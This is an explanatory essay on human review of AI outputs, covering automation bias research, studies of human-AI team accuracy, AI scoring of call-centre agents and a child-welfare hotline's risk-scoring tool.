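# Human-in-the-loop review of AI outputs: what the machine reads first and what people decide last

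## What human-in-the-loop review is

In human-in-the-loop review, an AI system produces a preliminary output about a case, and a person must decide before that output takes effect. The output can be a score, a flag (a mark that the case needs attention), a draft or a recommendation. The person who decides is the reviewer, and a decision that differs from the AI's output is an override. Hospitals use human-in-the-loop review to read scans, child-protection agencies use it to screen calls from the public, and AI companies use it to check what their own models write.

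The phrase "human in the loop" is older than most of these uses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where a person had to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's labels and corrections feed further training. These different origins probably explain some of the current confusion about the term. One writer uses it for a person who labels training examples, and another for a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation.

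*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test that settles most cases, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without the person, they are in the loop and work as a gate. If the system goes ahead by default and the person can only step in to stop or change it, they are "on" the loop and work as a switch. For example, a manager who must approve each refund is a gate, while a manager whose refunds go through unless they object within the hour is a switch, even though the two arrangements might look almost identical on the manager's screen. Some writers also describe people who set objectives and look only at aggregate results as "over" the loop.

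Under this test, any mandatory sign-off counts as being in the loop, so an official who approves every recommendation unread is as much in the loop as one who studies each file. A sign-off is a token review if the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest but slowest kind of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

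### Why put a person there

The case for human-in-the-loop review is that software and people can divide the work. Software can go through every call, scan or claim in the time a person needs for a handful. But it can only use what somebody recorded, so a person is needed to supply what the record lacks. Often the record is a surface metric, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for something harder to observe. For example, a call centre may judge service by average handle time, which is roughly the minutes an agent spends per call.

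*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, describes the reviewer's job as adding context that the model has no access to, weighing the tool's known strengths and weaknesses, applying professional judgement and taking responsibility for the decision. People also have to make the value judgements. A model can rank families by risk, but somebody has to decide how many needless investigations are worth one prevented injury, and answer for that choice.

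The same paper gives reasons to doubt that this bargain survives general-purpose AI. A narrow tool does one technical job while the person does a different one beside it. When a general-purpose model does the whole analysis, a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out afresh, which removes most of the time saving. The paper concludes that nobody can have both the full productivity gain and the full safety of human judgement, and calls the hope of having both incoherent. That seems too strong as a general verdict, because checking sometimes takes much less effort than doing. For example, a surgeon can see that a draft note names the wrong knee without writing the note again. But the paper is right that the effort of checking matters. Review is worthwhile when a reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one with less effort than producing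 the right one would take, and whether that holds varies a lot from task to task.

*Humanwashing* (2026) challenges developers' assurance that a human in the loop protects against system error. This assumes that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how an organisation divides the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

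**The AI sorts the cases, and people see only some of them.** Online content moderation often works like this. As *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes it, a model deals with posts that are obviously prohibited and passes the ambiguous ones to moderators, who can draw on cultural context and common sense. The moderators can correct errors only in what the model passes on. Where the model is confident and wrong, nobody looks. By Baum and Laux's test there is no human in the loop at all for those posts, whatever the platform says about its system as a whole. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, draws the practical lesson that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, since oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. (Its experiment tested the routing of outputs, on one task with one model, and did not observe any reviewers.)

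**The AI flags a case, and a person confirms.** Baum and Laux give the example of breast screening, in which software marks likely abnormalities on a mammogram and a radiologist examines the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend more tests. The reviewer can reject false flags but may not catch problems the software missed. A radiologist who reads the whole image may still find them, but a claims examiner who opens only the flagged files will not.

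**The AI drafts and a person edits.** Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. According to *For the record*, a review of research on such tools, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Editors are good at catching false statements, but omissions are harder because the editor has to notice that something is missing. Editing also took a mean of 4.5 minutes per note in simulation, which reduces the time saved by drafting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similar problems with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them before sending, and did not consistently save time.

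**The AI gives a second opinion after the person has judged.** Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that works this way. When a clinician enters something such as a diagnosis and leaves that field, a language model checks the record so far and returns a colour: green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must read and acknowledge before going on. The clinician still makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. The researchers came mostly from Penda and from OpenAI, whose model the tool used. A later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients found better clinical decisions but no significant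 change in patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's output can compare its advice with their own judgement, which gives them the best chance of catching the AI's mistakes. The comparison can also help them catch their own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises experiments in which judging first made people less likely to follow erroneous recommendations, but also made experts less likely to use advice that was more accurate than they were. Time may be less of an obstacle than one would guess. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and found that both took about equally long. When a system requires reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's output, researchers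 call it cognitive forcing, and it is one of the remedies they have tested.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s, in research on increasingly computerized cockpits. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids, and described the bias as relying on automated cues instead of actively looking for information. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on automated output that is wrong.

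*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for a response and gave a false instruction on six others. On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while people without it, watching the same gauges, missed 0.18. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen.

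The students underrated the aid they relied on, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their mistakes very well. With the aid, they got an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for people without it. Because the aid improved overall performance but also led to mistakes that hardly anyone made without it, it is hard to say simply that the students relied on it too much.

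Experienced pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on. In another of Skitka's experiments, student crews of two did no better on either kind of error than students working alone.

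Research on the bias has since moved to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Experts are susceptible too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and in about 7% of cases wrong AI advice led them to change a correct estimate. Other researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice, and some of these studies found larger effects.

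Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what the reviewer does with the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting AI advice that is right. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may have to use a system they distrust, and a questionnaire about trust does not measure whether they catch its errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" suggests the fault lies in the reviewer's attitude, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of a missed problem. The word is safest when used to describe what happened without implying a cause.

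### Two standards of success

If a hospital adds AI to its radiologists' work and accuracy goes up, whether that is a success depends on the comparison. One standard is that the radiologist and AI together must do better than the AI alone; if they don't, the reviewer adds cost and delay without adding accuracy. A more modest standard is that they must do no worse than the radiologist alone, so that adding the AI does no harm.

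Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use slightly stricter versions of both. They define "synergy" as the pair beating both the person alone and the AI alone, and "augmentation" as the pair beating the person alone. Augmentation is a sensible test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where full automation is allowed, synergy is the natural test, because if the pair doesn't beat both, one could use the better of the two alone.

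Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all of which had a person make the final decision. Human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a fairly large gap, but fell short of the better of person and AI by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and found much the same pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of person and AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the shortfall is based on much less evidence than the gain.

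The averages conceal differences between tasks. In one set of experiments from the 2024 analysis, the setup, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) stayed the same while the task changed. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If that is right, adding a human reviewer will lower accuracy on more tasks as models improve, unless the reviewer has information the model lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, when the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's, AI-assisted judgement is never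 the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

Many studies don't compare a reviewer using AI with the AI alone, which can make the reviewer look far more useful than they are. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where a person who merely forwards the AI's answer gets the same score as the AI. That person might look outstanding compared with unaided colleagues. None of these measurements includes the value of having someone who can be held to account, so an organisation could reasonably keep a reviewer who adds no accuracy, as long as it is clear that it is paying for accountability.

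### What a reviewer of flags can and cannot fix

A numerical example shows the limits of flagging. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases have a real problem, a base rate of 2%. The AI catches 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 cases.

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

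A person now reads 670 files instead of 10,000, but only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are right. Although the AI is fairly accurate, most of its flags are wrong. This is almost entirely because the base rate of problems is low, with 49 sound cases for every problem case. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases had a real problem, the same AI would raise 1,800 right flags and 400 wrong ones, and 82% of its flags would be right.

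At a 2% base rate, the reviewer's job is mostly to reject false flags. A reviewer who upholds 10% of the 490 false flags wrongs 49 people, while one who upholds half of them wrongs 245. If both also uphold all 180 correct flags, 21% of the first reviewer's findings are wrong, compared with 58% of the second's. An organisation that recorded only that a person had reviewed every flag could not tell the two reviewers apart.

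Without a reviewer, all 490 false flags would have stood, so even the credulous reviewer leaves fewer of them than the AI alone. The reviewer can't reduce the number of missed problems, because they never see the 20 that the AI didn't flag. They can increase it by dismissing correct flags, and dismissing a tenth of those raises it from 20 to 38. Whether the reviewer and the AI together do as well as an unaided person depends on how many of the 200 problems someone reading all 10,000 files would have found. The flags don't show this, so the organisation would also have to pay people to read unflagged files. Only about one in 467 of those has a real problem, so a random sample of 500 would turn up roughly one.

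## Call centres: scoring agents by call times and transcripts

Before software could score calls, call centres had trained evaluators listen to a few of each agent's recorded calls, mark them against a checklist and give the agent feedback. ("Agent" in this section means the employee who answers the phone.) Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, put the share of calls usually reviewed by hand at under 5%.

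Automated quality assurance software scores every recorded call or chat instead of a sample. The phone system already logs how long each call lasts. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, and a language model answers a checklist of questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer or resolved the issue. It answers each question yes or no, with a confidence score and a justification, and drafts coaching notes for the agent. Other products rate tone of voice and speaking pace, or alert managers to changes of mood and long silences, according to *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, which Salaam submitted to US senators in 2023 on behalf of a union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

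The scores then go to a supervisor. For *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) went through several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a large maker of call-centre software. The software's dashboards list agents by name, and supervisors can rank them by handle time, hold time or number of calls. Reports and alerts help supervisors find "outliers" to coach. The documentation describes what employers can do with the software, but Christl cautions that how they actually use it remains unclear.

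Some of the numbers used to score agents may take effect without review, although in principle a supervisor listens to a low-scoring call and decides whether the score is fair. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. One of them said that bonuses at the outsourcing company Teleperformance depended on a combination of statistics and two evaluations a week. If statistics affect pay directly, an agent can lose money because of a number that nobody reviewed, even if a supervisor corrects an unfair evaluation.

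### What average handle time counts

The best known of these numbers is average handle time:

average handle time = (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ number of calls

After-call work is mostly writing notes and updating records. If an agent takes 40 calls in a day and spends 200 minutes talking, 30 with callers on hold and 50 on after-call work, the average handle time is 280 ÷ 40, or 7 minutes. Employers have reason to watch average handle time because it determines how many agents they need. At a call centre that takes 10,000 calls a day, one extra minute per call adds about 167 hours of paid work a day.

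Call time is a surface metric and a poor measure of how well someone works. A long call may mean that the agent doesn't know the product, or that the customer has three overlapping faults on one account or has just lost her husband and is trying to close his contract. The computer may also be slow. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed 2,100 unionised call-centre workers in the United States for *Making Call Center Jobs Better*, and 86% reported technology that was too slow, while 80% reported frequent crashes or malfunctions. New agents take longer because they have to put callers on hold and ask a colleague, who may then fall behind too.

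A language model that reads the transcript can probably tell whether a call ran long because the caller was bereaved or because the agent was muddled, which a timer cannot do. But the transcript doesn't show the reason for a silence unless the agent mentions it. If nobody speaks for 90 seconds, the agent may be waiting for a frozen screen, reading the small print of a contract or looking at their phone. A supervisor who knows that the billing system was down that morning can tell these apart.

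### The mix of calls

Even a supervisor who knows why each long call took so long can misjudge agents by comparing their average call times, because two agents may take the same number of calls but different kinds.

| | Time on a simple call | Time on a complex call | Share of calls that are simple | Average handle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 min | 14 min | 90% | 5.0 min |
| Agent B | 3.5 min | 13 min | 50% | 8.25 min |

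A's average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5.0 minutes, and B's is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 13 = 8.25. B is faster on both kinds of call, yet B's average is 65% longer, so on a dashboard B looks like the agent who needs coaching. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing the agents on the same mix of calls removes the reversal. B would average 4.45 minutes to A's 5.0 on A's mix, and 8.25 to A's 9.0 on B's mix.

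Many phone systems don't assign calls at random, so the mix may not even out over a month. Christl describes "skill-based routing", which matches callers to agents by the agents' recorded skills, and "predictive routing", which uses past data to choose the agent likely to do best on the employer's chosen measure, such as average handle time.

Routing of this kind could produce the reversal alone. B is a minute faster than A on each complex call but only half a minute faster on each simple one, so the call centre saves half a minute whenever the system gives B a complex call in exchange for a simple one. If A and B each took 100 calls and shared the complex ones equally, they would need a total of 1,335 minutes, and B would average 6.35 minutes per call to A's 7.0. With the split in the table they need 1,325 minutes, ten fewer, but B appears 65% slower than A instead of 9% faster.

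The mix of calls also changes over time. Interviewed in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady of McMaster University said that AI systems now handle the simple questions, so most of the remaining calls are complicated ones from angry customers. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which 63.1% of call-centre workers had received customer complaints about AI systems that their employers had introduced. Suppose a chatbot handles two thirds of the simple calls that used to reach agents like A. Out of every 100 callers, 30 with simple questions and 10 with complex ones now get through, and A's average rises from 5.0 minutes to 6.5 although A works as fast as before. The chatbot saves the company almost half the time A used to spend on those 100 callers. But if management keeps the five-minute target, A can only meet it by spending 23% less time on every call.

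To find any of this out, a supervisor would need to see:

- the reason for each call, recorded in the same way for every agent
- how many calls of each kind an agent took, and the average time for each kind
- how the routing system shared out the calls, including those that colleagues transferred
- system faults and time spent helping colleagues
- whether the customer had to call again about the same problem

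Call-centre software can already record much of this. Genesys, for example, can log transfers and the time agents spend consulting each other, and can require agents to choose a code for the outcome of each call. But because agents enter the codes themselves, they have a reason to label borderline calls as difficult if their employer starts adjusting handle times for difficulty. The categories are also coarse, so two agents could have the same share of "complex" calls even if one of them takes all the calls about bereavements.

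### When handle time becomes a target

Once people try to improve a surface metric, it tends to become a poor measure of what it stood for, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Agents can reduce their handle time by solving problems faster, but it is easier to cut explanations short, transfer awkward callers or skip the notes.

For example, one agent might take 12 minutes to fix a fault properly, while another gets the customer off the phone in 6 minutes with advice that doesn't work. If that customer has to make three 6-minute calls before somebody fixes the fault, the company pays for 18 minutes of work instead of 12, even though the average handle time is half as long.

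The workers Dencik and colleagues interviewed, identified here by pseudonyms, described such pressures. Grace, who worked for the telecoms company BT, said that agents hurry customers because they know the call is taking too long. Paul, at Teleperformance in Greece, had to take the next call while still writing up the last one. Luca, also at Teleperformance, said that instead of helping callers, "you are meant to please the system".

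Targets can also contradict each other. Rhys at BT knew nearly all the processes for the company's products but had to follow mandatory scripts, which made his calls longer, while managers wanted them as short as possible. An automated checklist could make this worse. If the software marks down agents who skip a step of the script and the dashboard marks down agents who take too long, an experienced agent on a difficult call may have to accept a lower score on one of the two. Another BT worker, Nick, lost marks for schedule adherence when a customer's call ran a few minutes into his break, even though he couldn't reasonably have hung up.

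Grace also described an older adviser, an intelligent man who liked to listen to the customer before starting the work. His cases took longer, he didn't tick all the boxes, and the company eventually managed him out. Better information was unlikely to have helped, because Grace already understood why he was slow. Supervisors' knowledge is useful only if they are allowed to act on it. Joe, another BT interviewee and a former supervisor, said that senior managers decided what everyone had to worry about and that it changed every month.

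These interviews can't show how common such cases are. The researchers found many of the BT workers through union contacts, and they finished interviewing in early 2023, before language models were widely available for scoring calls. The problems with time targets are much older than that. They also aren't confined to telephone work, since AI companies' contractors set similar targets for people who rate model outputs.

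### The case for scoring every call

Employers have good reasons to want every call scored. One is that handle time is a poor measure of service, so it makes sense to look at what people said. The argument that monitoring gives a more accurate picture of people's work goes back at least to the 1980s, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

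Sampling misses rare problems. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 calls a month and gives out a customer's private details in five of them. An evaluator who listens to a random 5% of the calls, or 50, has about a 23% chance of hearing at least one of the five. Software that reads all 1,000 transcripts might find all five.

Small samples are also unfair to agents. An agent who meets the standard on 90% of calls has a 35% chance of a perfect score if an evaluator hears ten, and a 26% chance of scoring 80% or worse. A bonus could then depend mostly on which calls the evaluator picked, and evaluators also differ in how they score. Software can score every call on the same questions, and a full record can protect an agent. O'Brady told Isaacs that unions used to defend members after a bad call by pointing to their good statistics over the past year.

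Scoring more calls reduces the effect of bad luck but not of bias. If software misjudges an agent for the same reason on every call, a thousand scores will only make the wrong average look more reliable. Both speech recognition and the scoring of empathy could introduce such bias. In the recordings that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used, speech recognition had a word error rate of 11.2%, or roughly one error for every nine words, before the language model read anything. Salaam reports that some workers find the systems don't recognise certain pronunciations and styles of speech, and that workers of colour have complained of bias in tools that are supposed to judge empathy.

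### Verdicts that change with irrelevant details

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether language models apply a checklist consistently. They did the work at Observe.AI, which sells this kind of software, so they had access to real calls but also some interest in the result, though the findings are unfavourable to the product.

They took transcripts of 3,000 real calls from 12 industries and 30 checklist questions of the kind that call centres use, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were equally common as correct answers. Then they made altered copies of each call, changing one detail at a time that should make no difference to the verdict. They varied 13 kinds of detail:

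- **Who the agent seemed to be.** They swapped names and pronouns, added a brief phrase in Spanish or an "Inshallah", or had the agent mention using a screen reader.
- **Background information.** They left the conversation alone and put a note above it giving the agent's past scores, the agent's rank, the customer's status, earlier coaching notes, or trivia such as the weather.
- **Style.** They made the agent's wording more or less direct, polite, formal or sympathetic without changing what the agent did.

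A separate model checked that each rewritten conversation kept its original meaning, and people checked the results. The researchers then had 18 language models judge all the versions and counted how often two versions of the same call got opposite verdicts.

Averaged over all the altered details, the rate of reversed verdicts ran from 5.4% for the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4, to 13.0% for the least consistent, a small Llama model. Some of these reversals are random, since a model can give different answers to the same transcript. To measure that randomness, the researchers ran unaltered transcripts repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts changed 1.3% of the time on reruns, so most of its reversals seem to come from the altered details. DeepSeek-R1's changed 9% of the time on reruns and about 11% with altered details, which suggests that most of its reversals were random. Claude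 3.5 Haiku's verdicts never changed on reruns, but 10.6% of them reversed when a detail changed, so an employer who tested it only by running the same calls twice would have missed the problem.

Changing only a name had a fairly small effect. Verdicts flipped in about 6% of comparisons when the new name suggested a different ethnicity or religion, and in 6.8% when the agent's gender changed. When the agent's speech also contained cultural or religious expressions, the rates rose to 9.7% for ethnicity and 9.2% for religion. Past performance scores flipped 9.0% of verdicts, and a note about the customer's status, such as "VIP", flipped 9.6%. Giving the model coaching notes from earlier reviews had by far the largest effect, flipping 16.4%. The models' scores for how much the agent needed to improve moved by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, depending on which notes they were given.

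The result for coaching notes matters because an employer might reasonably try to fix a model's lack of context by adding an agent's history to each transcript. In this test, doing so made the verdict on the current call depend more on what somebody had written about previous calls. A human supervisor, who usually has the same notes, could make the same mistake.

The reversal rates are less alarming than they look. A reversal can go in either direction, so a rate of 6.8% for gender doesn't mean that the models marked women down. Some of the "irrelevant" details are arguably relevant to particular questions. One of the 30 asks whether the agent matched the customer's tone, and its guidance counts sounding "overly formal" against the agent, so a model that changes its verdict when the agent becomes more formal may be doing what it should. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller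 ones in the same family, and models newer than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, may do better still. Telling the models to be fair helped a little, lowering the reversal rate by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven of the eight models the researchers tried it on.

Plain mistakes may be a bigger problem than bias. On the original calls, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of three trained annotators 83% of the time, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku 79%. The balanced questions probably made this harder than ordinary work, in which most agents do greet the customer. Still, a model that gets only a tenth of its verdicts wrong will make an average of one mistake per call on a ten-question checklist.

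### What a supervisor can check

The experiment tested models, not supervisors, so it doesn't show how many of those mistakes a supervisor would correct. An employer could find out by slipping scores it knows are wrong into supervisors' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. It could also have some supervisors score the same calls without seeing the software's scores, to find out how much those scores sway them.

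If the software answers "yes, the agent confirmed the customer's problem" and quotes the line, a supervisor can check it in a few seconds. But if it answers "no, the agent never did", the supervisor has to go through the whole call to be sure, and the calls in the test lasted 20 minutes on average. Many checklist items ask whether the agent did something good, so the verdicts that count against agents will often be the slow ones to check. (Breaches of privacy are an exception, since the software can quote the offending words.) A supervisor with a dozen agents and a few hours a week for quality reviews can't go through many whole calls, and will probably accept most of the bad marks without checking them.

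The agent is often in a better position to object. They were on the call, may remember that the system froze, and have a strong incentive to find the mistake. If an employer let agents challenge their scores and had a supervisor listen to the whole call when they did, the supervisor would spend time on calls where someone already had a reason to doubt the software. Agents would still leave mistakes that raised their scores unchallenged.

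### Coaching and discipline

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the employer uses it. The Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* (2022) drew on interviews with workers, including customer service agents in India whose software detected keywords and tone and offered advice during calls. Some of their employers used the software's assessments only for coaching, so the agents could put the feedback in context and follow the suggestions that made sense. Other employers fed the assessments directly into performance evaluations, where the context was often "flattened or missing".

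An agent who gets a prompt to slow down knows whether the caller was deaf or in a hurry, and can ignore the prompt if it doesn't suit the call. Once the prompt counts towards a monthly score, the person reading the score doesn't have that information. Partnership on AI found a similar split over advice during calls. Agents at some companies could treat it as a suggestion, while others had to follow it except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Both groups remembered times when they thought the advice was wrong, but those who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave. Salaam describes a worse case, where prompts recommend something that breaks company policy and the agent can face discipline for following them.

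Researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed nearly 3,000 CWA call-centre members in 2023. According to Salaam, most respondents said that automated feedback tools increased their stress, and similar shares said that the tools did not make work fairer, easier or more interesting and did not improve customer service. But tools for training and for finding product and customer information were associated with higher job satisfaction. The agents in India also appreciated software that filled in callers' details, which spared their eyes and wrists.

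Salaam was making the union's case to politicians and gave majorities rather than percentages. Surveys like this also can't establish that the tools caused the stress, since employers who buy monitoring software may be stricter in other ways. The earlier survey by Doellgast and O'Brady, carried out in 2017, has more detail and points in the same direction. About 70% of respondents felt that their employer used monitoring data mainly for discipline, and around 30% agreed that it helped to develop their skills. They thought better of their supervisors: 54% said that their supervisor gave them helpful feedback. (The respondents were only about 5% of the workers whom the union represented at those companies, and people with grievances may have been likelier to answer.)

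Full transcripts make both coaching and discipline easier. An agent who takes 10,000 calls a year and makes a mistake in 1% of them makes 100 mistakes. A 5% sample would find about five of these, while a search of every transcript could find all 100, enough for a thick file on someone who is right 99% of the time. O'Brady told Isaacs that managers who want to get rid of someone, perhaps for complaining about conditions or taking a lot of leave, can now collect evidence this way, and that arbitrators often don't see it as targeted. The file means little unless the agent's colleagues are searched in the same way. A reviewer who sees only the 100 mistakes could confirm that they are all genuine and still reach an unfair decision.

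CWA union contracts let employers use monitoring for coaching but not for discipline, and require them to give notice of monitoring sessions and allow agents time between calls. O'Brady knew of one agreement that forbids keyword searches of calls, and of cases in Germany and Italy where employers can monitor teams but not individuals. Team averages would hide the difference between A and B if they were on the same team, though a team that specialised in complex calls would still look slow.

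Most workers have no such protection, or don't know whether they do. When Equitable Growth surveyed 1,634 US union members in early 2025, about 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and more than 40% weren't sure what their contract said. The least common provisions let workers see the data employers had collected about them. Without that right, an agent in B's position might have to rely on whatever legal limits apply to automated management to find out that their calls were harder than everyone else's. Uber drivers have tested such limits in court.

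## A child-abuse hotline: risk scores and call screeners

At the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the model and the call screeners work from different information. The model scores a family from government records, with no information about why somebody rang. The screener knows why they rang but has little time to go through the records. By contrast, a call-centre supervisor who doubts a score can listen to the call that the software scored.

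Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gets about 15,000 calls a year from people worried about a child. Many describe a need such as housing rather than abuse, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). State law requires the county to investigate calls that allege abuse in the legal sense, such as physical or sexual abuse, but the county can choose what to do about most others. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) lists poor supervision, unsanitary homes, truancy and parents' drug use as examples of these discretionary cases, and notes that they sometimes point to serious problems and sometimes only to poverty. Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a risk score to help with these calls.

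### From the phone call to the decision

The screener questions the caller, looks up the household in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener runs the tool only after making this recommendation, and the tool gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. If the county investigates, a caseworker visits the family. Neither that caseworker nor any later one sees the score, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024) in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

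The developers trained the model on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using about 800 items of administrative data. For each child, the first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years and whether the child would go into foster care in that time. Screeners saw the highest score that any child in the household received on either prediction. The county later dropped the prediction of repeat reports, because a family can attract them for reasons other than serious abuse.

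The county also attached rules to certain scores. At first, a foster-care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could overrule this by documenting a reason. Under the rules Allegheny County DHS described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 displays "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 in a household where every child is at least seven displays "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects no investigation. Supervisors, who are still a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, can change either preselected answer and regularly do.

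### What only one side knows

Screeners could look up the same records before the county had a model, but they couldn't read and weigh all of them for every call. Allegheny County DHS says screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. If those risk levels come from the model's scores, the figures measure how often screeners' decisions differed from those scores, not necessarily how often screeners were wrong.

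For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. In one case, a family with several earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services scored 20. But the child was already in juvenile detention, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool brought up the low-risk protocol for a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and somebody had reported the same thing before.

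A third family scored 11, which the screener considered low. The caller said that a single mother of four was using drugs, some of her children were young, one had recently been truant, and some had bad dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation, but said that one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough.

The screeners could improve on these scores because they knew what the call was about, even without being better at statistics than the model. But the model can weigh hundreds of records the same way every time, which no screener can do between calls.

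The tool doesn't show the reasons for a score, so some screeners reran it with slightly different data to work out what had changed the number. Without those reasons, a screener can tell that a score doesn't fit the case but will struggle to tell whether the software calculated it correctly, and for more than a year the software sometimes miscalculated scores.

### Miscalculated scores

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of a family's real history, so screeners had seen wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this error to test whether screeners followed the wrong scores. The study covered 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. For each report,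 it compared the score screeners saw with the score the model should have given. In most cases the two were equal or close. If screeners simply followed the scores they saw, families with the same displayed score would be equally likely to be investigated, whether or not that score was right.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. In this band, the county opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

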